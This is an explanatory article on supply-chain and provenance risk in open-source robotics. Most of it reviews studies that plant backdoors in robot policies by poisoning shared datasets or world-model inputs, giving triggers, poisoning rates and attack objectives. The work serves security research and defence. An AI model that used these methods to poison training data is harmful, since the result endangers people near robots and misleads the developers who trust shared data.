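# Data provenance and supply-chain risk in open-source robotics and embodied AI

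## How robot builders reuse shared data, models and code

Open-source robotics means building robots from designs, software, training data and trained models published for anyone to use. It overlaps with embodied AI, which is artificial intelligence for machines that act in the physical world. Engineers used to write explicit equations and rules for a robot's movements. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how many now train a neural network on recordings of people performing the task. The trained network, called a policy, chooses the robot's actions. Making the recordings takes hours of human work and training large networks takes expensive computing, so builders often use recordings and trained networks published by strangers.

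A robot's software supply chain consists of the code packages, datasets and model weights (the numbers a network learns in training) that come from others, along with the platforms that deliver them. The main platform is the Hugging Face Hub, a public site where users upload and download code, datasets and models. Supply-chain risk is the chance that one of these parts arrives faulty or sabotaged. Provenance is the record of where a dataset or model came from, who made it, what they made it from, and how people changed it afterwards.

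### From a recorded episode to a working robot

A hypothetical hobbyist has an SO-101, a small robot arm with 3D-printable parts that costs about €225. She moves a "leader" arm by hand, a "follower" arm copies the movement, and her computer records what happens. Each recorded demonstration, called an episode, contains camera frames, joint positions, actions and a text instruction such as "put the red cube in the bowl". She records thirty episodes with LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics library, and uploads them to the Hugging Face Hub.

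LeRobot saves the recordings in a common format, LeRobotDataset. According to Hugging Face's *Releasing physical AI data & models*, the current version has three folders. The "meta" folder holds general information, statistics and the list of tasks. The "data" folder holds Parquet tables with the joint positions and actions for each moment, and the "videos" folder holds the camera recordings as MP4 files. Each of these files holds many episodes. Because everyone's data is in the same format, a stranger can load the hobbyist's dataset with one line of code that contains her account name and the dataset's name.

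The person who uploads a robotics dataset is the main person to have checked its tables and videos. Hugging Face's *LeRobot Community Datasets* (2025) includes an advisory recording checklist (steady cameras, the correct robot type, a clear task description). The hub also shows the word "Safe" beside files that have passed its automatic scans, but this label can mean little. The hub marks the card for capstone53's robotics dataset *2026* "Safe", although the card is 146 bytes long and contains only a few tags and one sentence stating that the dataset's maker used LeRobot. Anyone who downloads such a dataset has to trust that the videos match the instructions and that the recorded actions are the ones the arm performed.

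Next, a laboratory pools her episodes with other people's. Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) document this step unusually well in *MolmoAct2*. Their team, from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, gathered 1,222 public datasets for the SO-101 and its predecessor, the SO-100. The datasets came from 377 users and held 38,059 episodes, about 184 hours of robot activity. The team used them, along with larger collections, to train a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that turns camera images and a text instruction into robot actions.

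The laboratory checked that the files it took were complete and readable, removed datasets that looked like evaluation runs, and checked licences and software versions. It then scored quality with TOPReward, a method that gives a general vision-language model a video and the task instruction and uses the probability the model assigns to the answer "True" as the score. Fang and colleagues averaged this score over three sampled episodes per dataset and kept the datasets above a threshold they had set using human-audited collections. The average dataset in the pool has 31 episodes, so the score rests on roughly a tenth of them. These filters are sensible for sloppy recordings, but none of them checks for sabotage. A manipulated episode would pass if it fell outside the sample or showed a convincing success.

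Other laboratories use the same shared data. *SmolVLA* (2025), which introduced a small VLA model from Hugging Face, lists its community datasets by account and name. The model's developers used a vision-language model to rewrite the task descriptions. *RoboJEPA* (2026) uses a mixture of 23 datasets containing 2.87 million recordings, of which 21,500 are LeRobot recordings from SO-101 arms. The hobbyist's thirty episodes can therefore end up in several models without anyone having to tell her.

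The laboratory then publishes a checkpoint, a saved file of model weights that others can download and run or train further. A base model is a general-purpose checkpoint meant for further training. The repository for Hugging Face's *smolvla_base*, the SmolVLA checkpoint, is 915 MB. The checkpoint doesn't store the training episodes as separate recordings that anyone could open and watch, so whoever downloads it has to trust the laboratory's list of datasets and its description of how it filtered them, if it published either.

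In the last step, a company adapts the checkpoint to its own robot by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on the company's own, usually smaller, dataset. Hugging Face's documentation page *SmolVLA* recommends starting with about 50 episodes of the task. In Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), one command fetches and fine-tunes a checkpoint, and another runs the result on an arm.

Fine-tuning can leave much of a downloaded model unchanged. In *SmolVLA HSR V1*, the user ashley77 adapted SmolVLA to a mobile robot. This user had 388,000 episodes to train on, far more than most companies would collect, but trained only 99.9 million of the model's 450 million parameters. The remaining 350 million or so stayed as downloaded. A company that fine-tunes a model will normally check whether the robot does its job in the company's own workshop. A good result shows that the policy is competent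 under the conditions tested, but the company is still trusting how it behaves under other conditions.

The company also relies on shared code. A dependency is a package that other software needs to run. LeRobot, for example, needs PyTorch, a library for training neural networks. In the July 2026 release, Hugging Face cut LeRobot's basic dependencies by roughly 40% and used a lock file, a list of exact package versions, for its own development and testing. The release also lets outside developers add robots, cameras and policies through plugin packages. Each plugin the company installs puts another outside developer's code on the computer that controls the motors.

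Recordings of trained policies can also become training data for new models. One of LeRobot's new running modes records the robot continuously and uploads the episodes to the hub, where other laboratories may find them. Some of those episodes will show a policy failing. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) presents 3,718 episodes from SO-101 arms. Trained policies produced 3,118 of them, and 2,288 of those attempts failed. Each episode is labelled with its outcome and, where a policy was in control, the name of the checkpoint. Anyone who copied the videos without these labels could easily train a new model to imitate the failures.

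### The scale of sharing

By September 2025, more than 2,200 contributors had shared over 16,000 datasets in the LeRobotDataset format, according to Cadene and colleagues. More than half came from SO-100 and SO-101 arms. The figures are very different for the Panda, a far more expensive arm made by Franka Emika and common in research laboratories. The table adds together the figures for the two SO arms and uses arithmetic averages.

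| Robot arm | Datasets | Episodes | Episodes per dataset | Downloads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SO-100 and SO-101 | 9,126 | 136,809 | about 15 | 598,283 |
| Panda | 588 | 926,776 | about 1,576 | 1,878,395 |

A laboratory that wants many Panda episodes has a few hundred uploads to assess, and the most popular are academic collections with published descriptions. There are only about a seventh as many SO episodes, but to use them all, the laboratory would have to assess over nine thousand uploads, most of them small. A corrupted Panda dataset would probably spread more widely, however, because the average Panda dataset has about 3,200 downloads, compared with 66 for the average SO dataset.

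Newer counts show steep growth, though they measure different things. In its spring survey, Hugging Face (2026) counted 26,991 robotics datasets on its hub for 2025, up from 1,145 in 2024, which made robotics the site's largest dataset category. AI World's *From the bottom to the top* (2025) gives the same figures, but it sorts datasets by the task their uploaders assign and not by file format, so the figures do not continue the count that gave 16,000. In May 2026 the hub passed one million datasets of all kinds, and robotics and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) was the fastest-growing category, according to AI World's *Hugging Face reaches 1 million datasets on their platform* (2026). At about the same time, topicqueue's newsletter *You can reproduce the whole robot now* put the number of LeRobot datasets above 58,000, a second-hand figure best treated as a rough indication.

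### How a shared part can do harm

Some shared components can run malicious code on the computer that loads them. A software package is a program, and some model file formats can also run code when opened. An attacker whose code runs this way can do whatever the user's account permits, from stealing passwords to sending commands to the robot's motors. The malicious code has to be in the file or in something the file fetches, so a scanner has something to search for.

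In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training data so that the trained model misbehaves, but does not compromise the computer itself. A poisoned model may be worse at its task. It may also contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger can be a word in the instruction, an object on the table, a mark in the image or a position of the robot's arm.

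The reason a scanner is of little use here lies in how a policy learns. In imitation learning, the method behind most of these models, training searches for the weights θ that make the model's actions match the recorded ones as closely as possible. In simplified form it minimises

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(o_i, x_i),\, a_i\big)$$

Here $o_i$ is what the cameras and joint sensors recorded at one moment, $x_i$ is the instruction, $a_i$ is the action the demonstrator took, $f_\theta$ is the model and $\ell$ measures the error. A poisoned episode adds terms to the same sum. Its video is valid and its table holds plausible joint angles. If the recorded action is to knock the cup over whenever a blue mug is in view, training adjusts the weights to reproduce that action because doing so lowers the error.

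After training, the behaviour is spread over a very large number of weights, none of which means anything by itself. Malware scanners look for known malicious code or suspicious commands, and a file of numbers contains neither. A person who watched the right episode might notice something odd, but Fang and colleagues' pool of SO-100 and SO-101 data alone runs to 184 hours. Based on their sampling weights, the pool supplied 27% of the samples in the first phase of robot training, which works out to about one sample in 4,500 for an average dataset in the pool. Experiments are needed to show whether so small a share can plant a backdoor.

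Much of the trouble with shared parts involves no attacker. Cadene and colleagues found 2,370 datasets whose robot type was "unknown", and users had downloaded such datasets more than 711,000 times. The same joint angles mean a different movement on a different arm, so a missing robot type can spoil otherwise good training data. Licences are sometimes missing too. In *Open source License info*, a post on the hub page of the SmolVLA base model, hongjianfan wanted to fine-tune the model for a conference demonstration, found no licence in its description, and asked Hugging Face to add one. Without a licence, a company may have no clear permission to sell a working robot built with the model.

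### Provenance, integrity and authenticity

In software security, integrity means that a file has not changed since a given moment. The usual test is a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that in practice changes if anyone alters even one byte. The fine-tuned checkpoint *smolvla_busybox_buttons_25k* from pravsels comes with a list of hashes made with the standard SHA-256 method, so a user can detect a damaged download. A hash stored next to the file is weak protection against an intruder who takes over the account, because the intruder can replace both.

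Integrity also depends on recording which version was used. *RoboJev* (2026), a model that judges whether a robot has succeeded, drew on a large pooled repository without pinning a complete past revision of it, so nobody can reconstruct all of its training inputs byte for byte.

Authenticity means that a file comes from whom it claims to come from. On the hub, the main evidence of this is the account name. A user named qualiaadmin uploaded a copy of the SmolVLA base model under its original name, smolvla_base. The accompanying card, Hugging Face's *SmolVLA*, still has the line "Designed by Hugging Face". The upload note calls the copy a fork (a copy that others may change), and there is no sign of bad intent, but a hurried reader could mistake it for the original. In typosquatting, an attacker exploits this kind of mistake by publishing a malicious package, dataset or model under a name that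 people will confuse with a popular one. Unofficial copies are also part of ordinary research. *PhysicsLENS* (2026), a test of video-generating models, took frames from an unofficial copy of the AgiBot World robot dataset and marked it as such. Digital signatures, which tie a file to the holder of a cryptographic key, are stronger evidence of origin than a name.

Provenance includes what went into a part and what people did to it. The pravsels checkpoint has a short but useful provenance record that lists the base model, dataset, hardware and exact training step.

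A file can be intact, come from its stated source and have an accurate provenance record, and still be harmful. Suppose the hobbyist with the SO-101 wants to cause harm. She records fifty episodes on her own arm, and in five of them she puts a blue mug on the table and knocks the cup over, while the instruction still reads "pick up the cup". She uploads them under her own name with an accurate account of the date, the arm, the cameras and the software. The laboratory's copy matches her hash, and both the source and the provenance record are accurate. A model trained on the dataset may still learn to knock cups over when it sees a blue mug. If somebody later notices the pattern, the laboratory can use the record to withdraw the dataset and find the checkpoints that depend on it, provided that those who trained them also kept records, but the record would not have revealed the problem beforehand.

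## Poisoned episodes in a shared dataset: the smolVLA experiment

In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) tested this kind of sabotage with equipment a hobbyist could afford: an SO-101 arm, the LeRobot library, a consumer graphics card and the public SmolVLA base checkpoint. They asked how few poisoned episodes it takes to put a backdoor into a policy. Most earlier attacks on VLA models were tested only in simulation, so figures from a physical arm are useful even though the experiment is small.

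The arm had to pick up a blue Lego brick from a random spot and place it on a black square. An experienced operator used a leader arm to record 400 episodes of 15 seconds each. One camera was mounted about 60 cm above the bench, facing down, and another was mounted on the wrist. Bühler and Schutera set aside 80 episodes for testing and used the other 320 for training. They first trained the base checkpoint on the clean episodes for 100,000 steps. They then trained three models from the resulting checkpoint for another 40,000 steps each: one on the 320 clean episodes alone, one with a single poisoned episode added, and one with three.

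### How the model learns two behaviours

Bühler and Schutera made each poisoned episode from a clean one. They put the trigger word "!Imperio" in front of the instruction, which then read "!Imperio Place the blue Lego on the black square", and replaced every recorded action with the same fixed joint position, wherever the brick lay. They also repeated the first camera frame for the whole episode, so the poisoned video is a still picture, though their account gives this change less attention.

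The training objective from the previous section now has two parts. Writing $\kappa$ for the trigger word and $a^{\dagger}$ for the fixed joint position, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i \in \text{clean}} \ell\big(f_\theta(o_i, x_i),\, a_i\big) + \sum_{j \in \text{poisoned}} \ell\big(f_\theta(o_j, \kappa x_j),\, a^{\dagger}\big)\Big]$$

Without the trigger word, similar scenes with the same instruction would be paired with two incompatible actions, and the 320 clean episodes would outweigh the three poisoned ones. The trigger word removes this conflict, so a network that links the fixed position to the word can fit the poisoned episodes with almost no effect on its fit to the clean ones. The poisoned behavior is also very easy to learn, because the target action is the same six numbers throughout each episode.

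### Two kinds of failure

Bühler and Schutera ran 120 trials with each of the three models, 360 in all. They tested three wordings of the instruction under four conditions (no trigger word, or the trigger word at the start, middle or end), with ten trials per combination. A trial counted as a success if the brick was in the square within 30 seconds.

With three poisoned episodes in the training data, the arm failed in all 90 trials where the instruction contained the trigger word. With one poisoned episode, it succeeded in six of the 90 (6.7%). The word's position in the instruction made little difference, although it had always come first in training. When the instruction did not contain the word, all three models succeeded about half the time. Bühler and Schutera attribute this modest rate to the 30-second limit, the random position of the brick, limited computing power, and noise from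 the cameras and motors.

A success rate does not show how the arm fails, so they added a measure of trajectory error. They compared the joint angles that each model predicted for the 80 reserved episodes with the angles the operator had actually recorded, and averaged the difference into an error $E$. They then rescaled it:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{E - E_{\min}}{E_{\max} - E_{\min}}$$

where $E_{\min}$ and $E_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest errors in the study. A score of 1 is therefore the best result that any of the models achieved under any condition, and 0 is the worst. It cannot be read as a number of degrees.

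Without the trigger word, all three models scored about 0.94. With the word, the model trained on three poisoned episodes fell to 0.17 because it sent the arm to the fixed position. The model trained on one poisoned episode stayed at 0.94 but failed 14 of 15 trials. Its predictions were close to the operator's movements but not close enough to finish the task. This can happen because the score compares predictions with recordings of successful runs. On the bench, a small error changes the next camera image and the next joint position, and further errors build on it until the gripper misses the brick.

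If the arm locked into one pose whenever a certain word appeared, its operator would easily notice the fault, and a technician could probably trace it. But when the arm reaches for the brick and misses, the cause looks like mediocre training, especially because this arm missed about half the time anyway.

### What 360 trials can establish

When the instruction contained "!Imperio", the single poisoned episode lowered the success rate from 27.8% (25 of 90 trials) to 6.7%. That is a drop of 21 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 32 if the trials are independent. Bühler and Schutera's text overstates the effect by comparing the 6.7% with the 50% success rate for clean instructions. About 22 points of that difference come from the unfamiliar word itself, which also lowered the unpoisoned model's success rate. Bühler and Schutera mention this weakness among their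 limitations and make the right comparison in one of their figure captions.

The experiment included no other strange word, so the poisoned models may react to odd words in general rather than to "!Imperio" in particular. An extra model trained on an episode with the trigger word and normal actions would also have helped by showing how much of the damage comes from the false actions.

The result for three poisoned episodes is firmer. If the true success rate under the trigger is $p$, the chance of 90 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{90}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 3.3%, so the true rate is very probably below that. But the calculation applies only to this trained model, on this bench, with these three wordings. Bühler and Schutera trained one model for each number of poisoned episodes, and tested only one task, one type of robot and one harmful behaviour. Another training run, or three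 different source episodes, might give a stronger or weaker backdoor, and more trials with the same model would not reveal this variation.

The evidence that the attack leaves normal performance intact is weaker than the headline suggests. Each model had only 30 trials without the trigger word. Fifteen successes in 30 are consistent with a true success rate of about 31% to 69%, so poisoning could have lowered normal performance by ten percentage points without anyone noticing. The steady score of 0.94 on the 80 reserved episodes is better evidence, but the one-episode model shows that a good score does not guarantee that the arm finishes the task.

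### A share of the data or a count of episodes

Three poisoned episodes among 323 are 0.93% of the data. Bühler and Schutera round this to 1% and project it onto a LeRobot community corpus of 22,900 episodes from 481 datasets. At that rate, an attacker would need about 230 poisoned episodes, roughly the number in five average datasets from the corpus. The attacker wouldn't need a robot to make them, because the method reuses existing frames. If the attack depends on the number of poisoned episodes rather than their share, three would still be enough, or 0.013% of the corpus. A hub might notice hundreds of odd recordings from one account but could miss three in an ordinary upload.

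The experiment cannot show which of these is right, because it used 320 clean episodes throughout. A test would need to keep the number of poisoned episodes constant and vary the number of clean ones.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, did this for language models. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. The same pattern held when they used poisoned fine-tuning data to make a model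 comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned ones needed. Phrases resembling the trigger mostly left the models' behaviour unchanged, so those backdoors were specific to their triggers, which nobody has yet shown for "!Imperio".

Whether poisoning requires a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of episodes matters a great deal for robotics. In Fang and colleagues' pool of SO-100 and SO-101 data, an average dataset supplied only about 0.02% of the training samples, far less than the 0.31% that even one poisoned episode represented in the smolVLA experiment. But an average dataset in the pool has 31 episodes, ten times the number that disabled the arm. A single malicious contributor of ordinary size would therefore have more than enough episodes to poison a laboratory training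 on this pool if the attack needs a fixed number, but would be harmless if it needs a fixed share.

The language-model result may not carry over directly. Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German, and left open whether complicated ones need more poison. Counting episodes may also be misleading. Bühler and Schutera trained for 40,000 steps on only about 80 minutes of recordings, so the three poisoned episodes were almost certainly repeated many times. In a corpus seventy times larger, the same amount of training would use each one far less often. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, in which case the number of repetitions would matter more than the number of files.

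A robotics corpus is also more varied than the data from one bench. Contributors use different arms, cameras and rooms, so a link the model learned between a word and a joint position in one setting might not carry over to another. Bühler and Schutera poisoned the last stage of training, with no clean training afterwards, whereas community corpora often go into base models that companies later fine-tune on their own recordings. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened the backdoors they had planted.

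*DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an attack may need very few poisoned episodes. The experiment poisoned fine-tuning data for OpenVLA, an openly available VLA model with seven billion parameters, and tested the model in the LIBERO simulator. The trigger was a red circle in the corner of the camera image, and the unwanted action was opening the gripper. Poisoning 0.31% of 432 episodes, or about one episode, made the gripper open within 0.05 seconds of the circle's appearance in 98.67% to 99.83% of trials. A word in the instruction was an unreliable trigger at such low amounts. These findings are hard to reconcile with the smolVLA result, though the model, the harmful action and the definition of success all differ. Like the smolVLA experiment, *DropVLA* kept its clean dataset the same size, so it does not show whether the attack depends on the share of poisoned episodes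 or their number.

### Objects and arm positions as triggers

Text triggers are a weak choice for poisoning a large dataset because its curators may rewrite the task descriptions. SmolVLA's developers did this automatically, which would probably have removed "!Imperio". *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of attacks on these models, also lists triggers in image pixels, objects on the table and the robot's state, which rewriting the descriptions would not remove.

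Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, used a physical object as the trigger. Their attack, GoBA, requires only the ability to contribute demonstrations, with no access to the model or its training. Human operators in the LIBERO simulator recorded episodes in which a box with a toxic-substance label was in the scene. The instruction still described the original task, such as putting a tin of soup in a basket, but the operator picked up the box and put it on the right side of the work surface. Poisoned episodes made up 10% of the training data.

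When the box was present, the original task failed almost every time. Zhou and colleagues also measured how often the arm completed the attacker's task. On average, it did so in 97.0% of trials with π0, another openly available VLA model, and 58.4% with OpenVLA, with no loss of performance when the box was absent. In most of the remaining OpenVLA trials, the gripper touched the box but did not complete the task. The object's colour and how easy it was to grasp affected the results considerably, but its size had little effect. *TMT* (2026), which proposes a detector that runs while the robot works, includes an example in which the arm carries off the toxic box in a coherent, purposeful movement and leaves the groceries where they are.

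*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) provides a common test bench for attacks on VLA models and adds a new attack, BackdoorVLA. Its trigger combines an object in the scene with the word "\*magic\*" in the instruction, and the attack replaces the recorded actions with those of another task. At a poisoning rate of 4%, three models carried out the attacker's task in 58.4% of simulated trials on average. Success rates ranged from 100% for OpenVLA on one set of tasks to 10% for a variant of π0 on another. On a real Franka arm, a blue cube and the trigger word made the robot put a piece of fried chicken on a plate or in a rubbish bin in 50% of trials. The robot's clean success rate was 60%.

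Two triggers worked less well than one well-chosen trigger. In simulation, the word alone achieved 66.7% and the object alone 46.2%. This differs from what Xu and colleagues found with words, possibly because a model needs more examples to learn to react to a word than to a mark in the image. Raising the poisoning rate did not always help. OpenVLA went from 61.1% at a 2% poisoning rate to 75.4% at 4%, then barely changed at 10%.

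GoBA and BackdoorVLA require much more complex behaviour than freezing on command, since the arm has to approach, grasp, carry and release an object. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) retested both attacks with only 1% of the demonstrations poisoned. The original task still failed in about 70% to 94% of triggered trials, depending on the model, but the arm completed the attacker's task in only 8% to 18%. It nearly always moved towards the trigger object and then went wrong, often between lifting and placing it. Huang and colleagues adapted both attacks themselves to show that their own, which requires control of the training process, does better, so the comparison may somewhat understate how well the older methods work. The gap between the two rates is still large enough to suggest that a few bad episodes may be enough to make a robot fail, while making it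 do something specific and complicated seems to take many more.

The hobbyist with the blue mug sabotaged five of her fifty episodes, the same 10% rate as in GoBA. A company that fine-tunes on her dataset alone would be training under roughly the conditions in which GoBA worked. In the pool of 38,059 episodes, her five would be 0.013%, a far smaller share than in any robotics experiment described here.

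In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a slight change in the arm's starting position as the trigger, rather than a word or object. A search program chose the change to be effective but hard to notice. They recorded 100 episodes for each of five tasks on a real SO-101 arm, and poisoned ten per task by reversing the sign of every action. They trained five kinds of model, including SmolVLA, and between 89.5% and 98.3% of triggered trials failed, depending on the task and model. Success in trials without the trigger fell by only a few percentage points.

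This evidence has a gap similar to the one in the smolVLA study. Guo and colleagues' main comparison gives no figure for an unpoisoned model that starts from the altered position, and such a model might also do worse. Huang and colleagues ran a similar check for their trigger object and found that an unpoisoned OpenVLA failed in 32.3% of trials with the object in view. Some of Guo and colleagues' simulator results are also puzzling. On LIBERO's long tasks, two of the poisoned models have attack success rates of 45.7% and 43.2%, although both failed more than half the time without any trigger. If the attack success rate counts failed tasks, as their definition suggests, the trigger did not make these two models fail more often.

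The attacker also has to set the arm's starting position, which Guo and colleagues imagine a maintenance technician doing during calibration. Someone with that access could damage the robot in simpler ways, so the method would mainly suit a saboteur who wants the failure to look like a malfunction. More constructively, a dataset's owner could use the method as a watermark, planting a secret starting position in the data and later testing whether someone else's model reacts to it. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the correct position ranked first among the candidates 97.3% of the time. Such a test would give the owner some evidence of a model's provenance even if its developers had not published a list of datasets.

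### What a person reviewing the data could notice

| Source | Trigger | Poisoned share | Tested on | Result with the trigger | Visible signs in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera | Word | 0.31% and 0.93% | Real SO-101 | Task succeeds in 6.7% and 0% of trials | Frozen video, strange word |
| Xu and colleagues | Red circle in the image | 0.31% | LIBERO | Gripper opens in 98.67–99.83% | Circle in the corner |
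| Zhou and colleagues | Object | 10% | LIBERO | Attacker's task completed in 97.0% (π0) and 58.4% (OpenVLA) | Arm picks up the wrong object |
| Li and colleagues | Object and word | 4% | LIBERO; real Franka arm | Attacker's task completed in 58.4%; 50% | Extra object, strange word |
| Guo and colleagues | Starting position | 10% | Real SO-101 | Task fails in 89.5–98.3% | Slightly unusual starting pose |

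Even a casual reviewer would notice the poisoned smolVLA episodes, because nothing moves for 15 seconds and the instruction begins with a word from a *Harry Potter* spell. A short program could also find them by searching for episodes with a constant action or an unchanging image. A more careful attacker could record the arm moving to the fixed position, which would leave the spell word as the main clue.

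GoBA is harder to catch automatically because the operators actually performed the recorded movements, so the video and the actions agree with each other and contradict only the instruction. A reviewer who reads "put the soup in the basket" and watches the arm pick up a toxic box will notice at once, but only if they open that episode. The starting-position attack is the hardest to spot on video, since there is no foreign object and the change of pose is small. The numerical data is a better place to look. If the recorded actions point one way and the arm's joints then move the other way, something is wrong with the episode.

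Fang and colleagues' quality filter is a sensible test for GoBA's kind of mismatch, but it is less reliable because it samples only three episodes from each dataset. If three episodes in an average dataset of 31 are poisoned, a random sample of three includes at least one of them only about 27% of the time. Even then, the filter would usually average the poisoned episode's low score with the scores of two normal episodes.

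## Harmless-looking videos that corrupt synthetic training data

A careful reviewer could have found something wrong in each of the poisoned episodes described so far. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) describes how a data supplier could deliver recordings of a robot doing exactly what the instruction asks. The harm appears only when a laboratory uses frames from those recordings to generate new episodes.

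Laboratories can avoid recording every episode by generating some with a world model, a neural network that predicts future video or future states of a scene. NVIDIA's *Enhance Robot Learning with Synthetic Trajectory Data Generated by World Foundation Models* presents a blueprint for doing this with the company's Cosmos models. In NVIDIA's DreamGen process, a laboratory adapts a world model to its robot with a small set of real demonstrations. It then supplies a starting image and an instruction, and the model generates a video of the robot doing the task. The video contains no motor commands, so the laboratory adds them with an inverse dynamics model, a network that estimates which action led from one frame to the next. It then trains a policy on the videos and estimated actions. Whoever supplied the starting image therefore has some influence over the new episode.

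### Two ways to steer a world model

Rathbun and colleagues imagine an attacker who sells or publishes demonstrations recorded by remote control. The attacker can change only the pixels of the videos, not the recorded actions, and the laboratory using the demonstrations chooses its own instructions and rewards. The recordings must also look safe and produce a safe policy if a laboratory trains on them directly. This last condition is an assumption, since the experiments did not include a policy trained directly on the altered recordings.

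*Visual Prompt Hijacking* targets text-conditioned world models, which generate a video from an image and an instruction. The attacker changes the frames slightly so that the model responds to a harmless instruction as it would normally respond to a dangerous one. In simplified form, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\tilde{x}}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t^{\dagger}}\Big[D\big(S(\tilde{x},t),\,S(x,t^{\dagger})\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \tilde{x}-x\rVert \le \beta$$

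Here $x$ is the original set of frames and $\tilde{x}$ the altered set, while $t$ is a harmless instruction and $t^{\dagger}$ a dangerous one. $S$ is the model's internal response to a set of frames and an instruction, $D$ measures the difference between two responses, and $\beta$ limits how far the colours may change. The average runs over many harmless instructions because the attacker doesn't know which one the laboratory will use. Cosmos-Predict 2.5, the main model in the experiments, generates video by removing noise in steps, so Rathbun and colleagues used the direction of those steps as $S$. They adjusted the pixels 400 times to bring the two responses closer.

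*Visual Transition Hijacking* targets action-conditioned world models, which predict the next state from the current state and an action. A laboratory can use such a model in place of a simulator to train a policy by reinforcement learning. The attacker alters a starting frame so that the predictions collapse into useless states unless the policy picks an action close to the attacker's choice, so training favours that action. The attacker also puts a trigger object in the altered scenes, and the policy learns to link the object with the action. Once the robot is in use, the attacker can trigger the action by putting the object in front of its camera.

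### A complete backdoor in a small simulated world

Rathbun and colleagues carried out the whole transition attack with Dino World Model, a small model for simple simulated tasks. The task was to steer an agent past a wall to a goal. They ran the training with five random seeds on clean data, and again with 5% of the starting states altered. The attacker's action was to move down and right at full strength.

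They then tested the policies in the task's ordinary simulator, without the world model. When the trigger was in view, the poisoned policies chose the attacker's action much more often than the clean ones and moved the agent into the bottom right corner. Without the trigger, they did the task as well as the clean policies. The experiment demonstrates a complete backdoor, from altered frames to a policy that misbehaves when the trigger appears, but only in a simulated agent with two dimensions of movement.

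The attack did not carry over easily to r2Dreamer, another world model for reinforcement learning. Even when Rathbun and colleagues gave it an image of pure noise, r2Dreamer produced a believable sequence of states. They had to poison 25% of the data and add a term to the attack that pushed the model towards low-value states whenever the learner chose an action other than the attacker's. On a reaching task, the average gap between the policy's action and the attacker's then fell from 1.41 to 0.51 when the trigger was present. The policy's normal performance did not suffer.

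Rathbun and colleagues attacked a larger model trained on real robot recordings, the action-conditioned version of Cosmos-Predict 2.5, using frames from DROID, a large collection of real demonstrations. The generated video deviated less from the clean version as the chosen action approached the attacker's, which is what the attack needs. However, they did not test whether a policy trained on the generated video would be corrupted.

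In a follow-up, *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) used a related method to poison policies trained in a different small world model, but they call the results largely inconclusive. They also attacked Cosmos 3, the successor to the Cosmos models in the first study. They could easily push its predictions away from the truth, but had more trouble steering them to a chosen outcome.

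### Vague instructions and unfamiliar scenes

To test the instruction attack, Rathbun and colleagues fine-tuned Cosmos-Predict 2.5 on LIBERO and built three new groups of kitchen and packing tasks in the same simulator. Each scene contained an object that would be dangerous if the arm mishandled it, such as a fork on a plate going into the microwave, a cereal box on a stove or a gun in a gift box. They counted the attack as successful if the generated video showed the arm making the movements for the dangerous task.

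The experiment used five altered inputs for each of nine dangerous objects, with four videos generated from each input. The table shows totals across all nine objects. A vague instruction might refer to "the toy train", and a specific one to "the blue and red toy train". The familiar camera position is the one in the model's training data, and the unfamiliar position is close to it.

| Camera position | Instruction | Videos showing the attacker's task | Range across objects |
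|---|---|---:|---:|
| Unfamiliar | Vague | 75 of 180 (42%) | 5–100% |
| Unfamiliar | Specific | 47 of 180 (26%) | 0–95% |
| Familiar | Vague | 27 of 180 (15%) | 0–50% |
| Familiar | Specific | 8 of 180 (4%) | 0–25% |

With unaltered frames, the arm went for the gun in 5% to 10% of videos and never for the other objects. Success rates varied widely between objects, which the averages don't show. In the top row, the gun and the cereal box account for 38 of the 75 successes. But with a vague instruction, moving the camera to the unfamiliar position raised the success rate for every object.

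The evidence that the attack works better in unfamiliar scenes is weaker. It worked best in the gift-box tasks, which differ most from the training data, but the objects also differed between tasks. The fork and knife were small, and in the stove tasks the model tended strongly to pick up a skillet or a moka pot regardless of the instruction.

A laboratory can partly protect itself by writing specific instructions, but many existing instructions are poor. *RoboWorM* (2026), a benchmark for video world models, took its instructions word for word from existing robot datasets and reports that some of the strings were not instructions. The supplier also chooses the objects, rooms and camera positions, and can pick ones the world model is unlikely to have seen. A laboratory would have little reason to object, because laboratories often buy more data to get unfamiliar scenes.

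### Why the VLA attack remains a proof of concept

The instruction attack was meant to put a backdoor into a VLA model, but Rathbun and colleagues never trained one on the generated videos. Even without an attack, the videos sometimes showed impossible grasps or objects appearing from nowhere. Their inverse dynamics model worked on ordinary LIBERO scenes but estimated actions badly in the new scenes. They suspect a version of Cosmos with several camera views would have helped.

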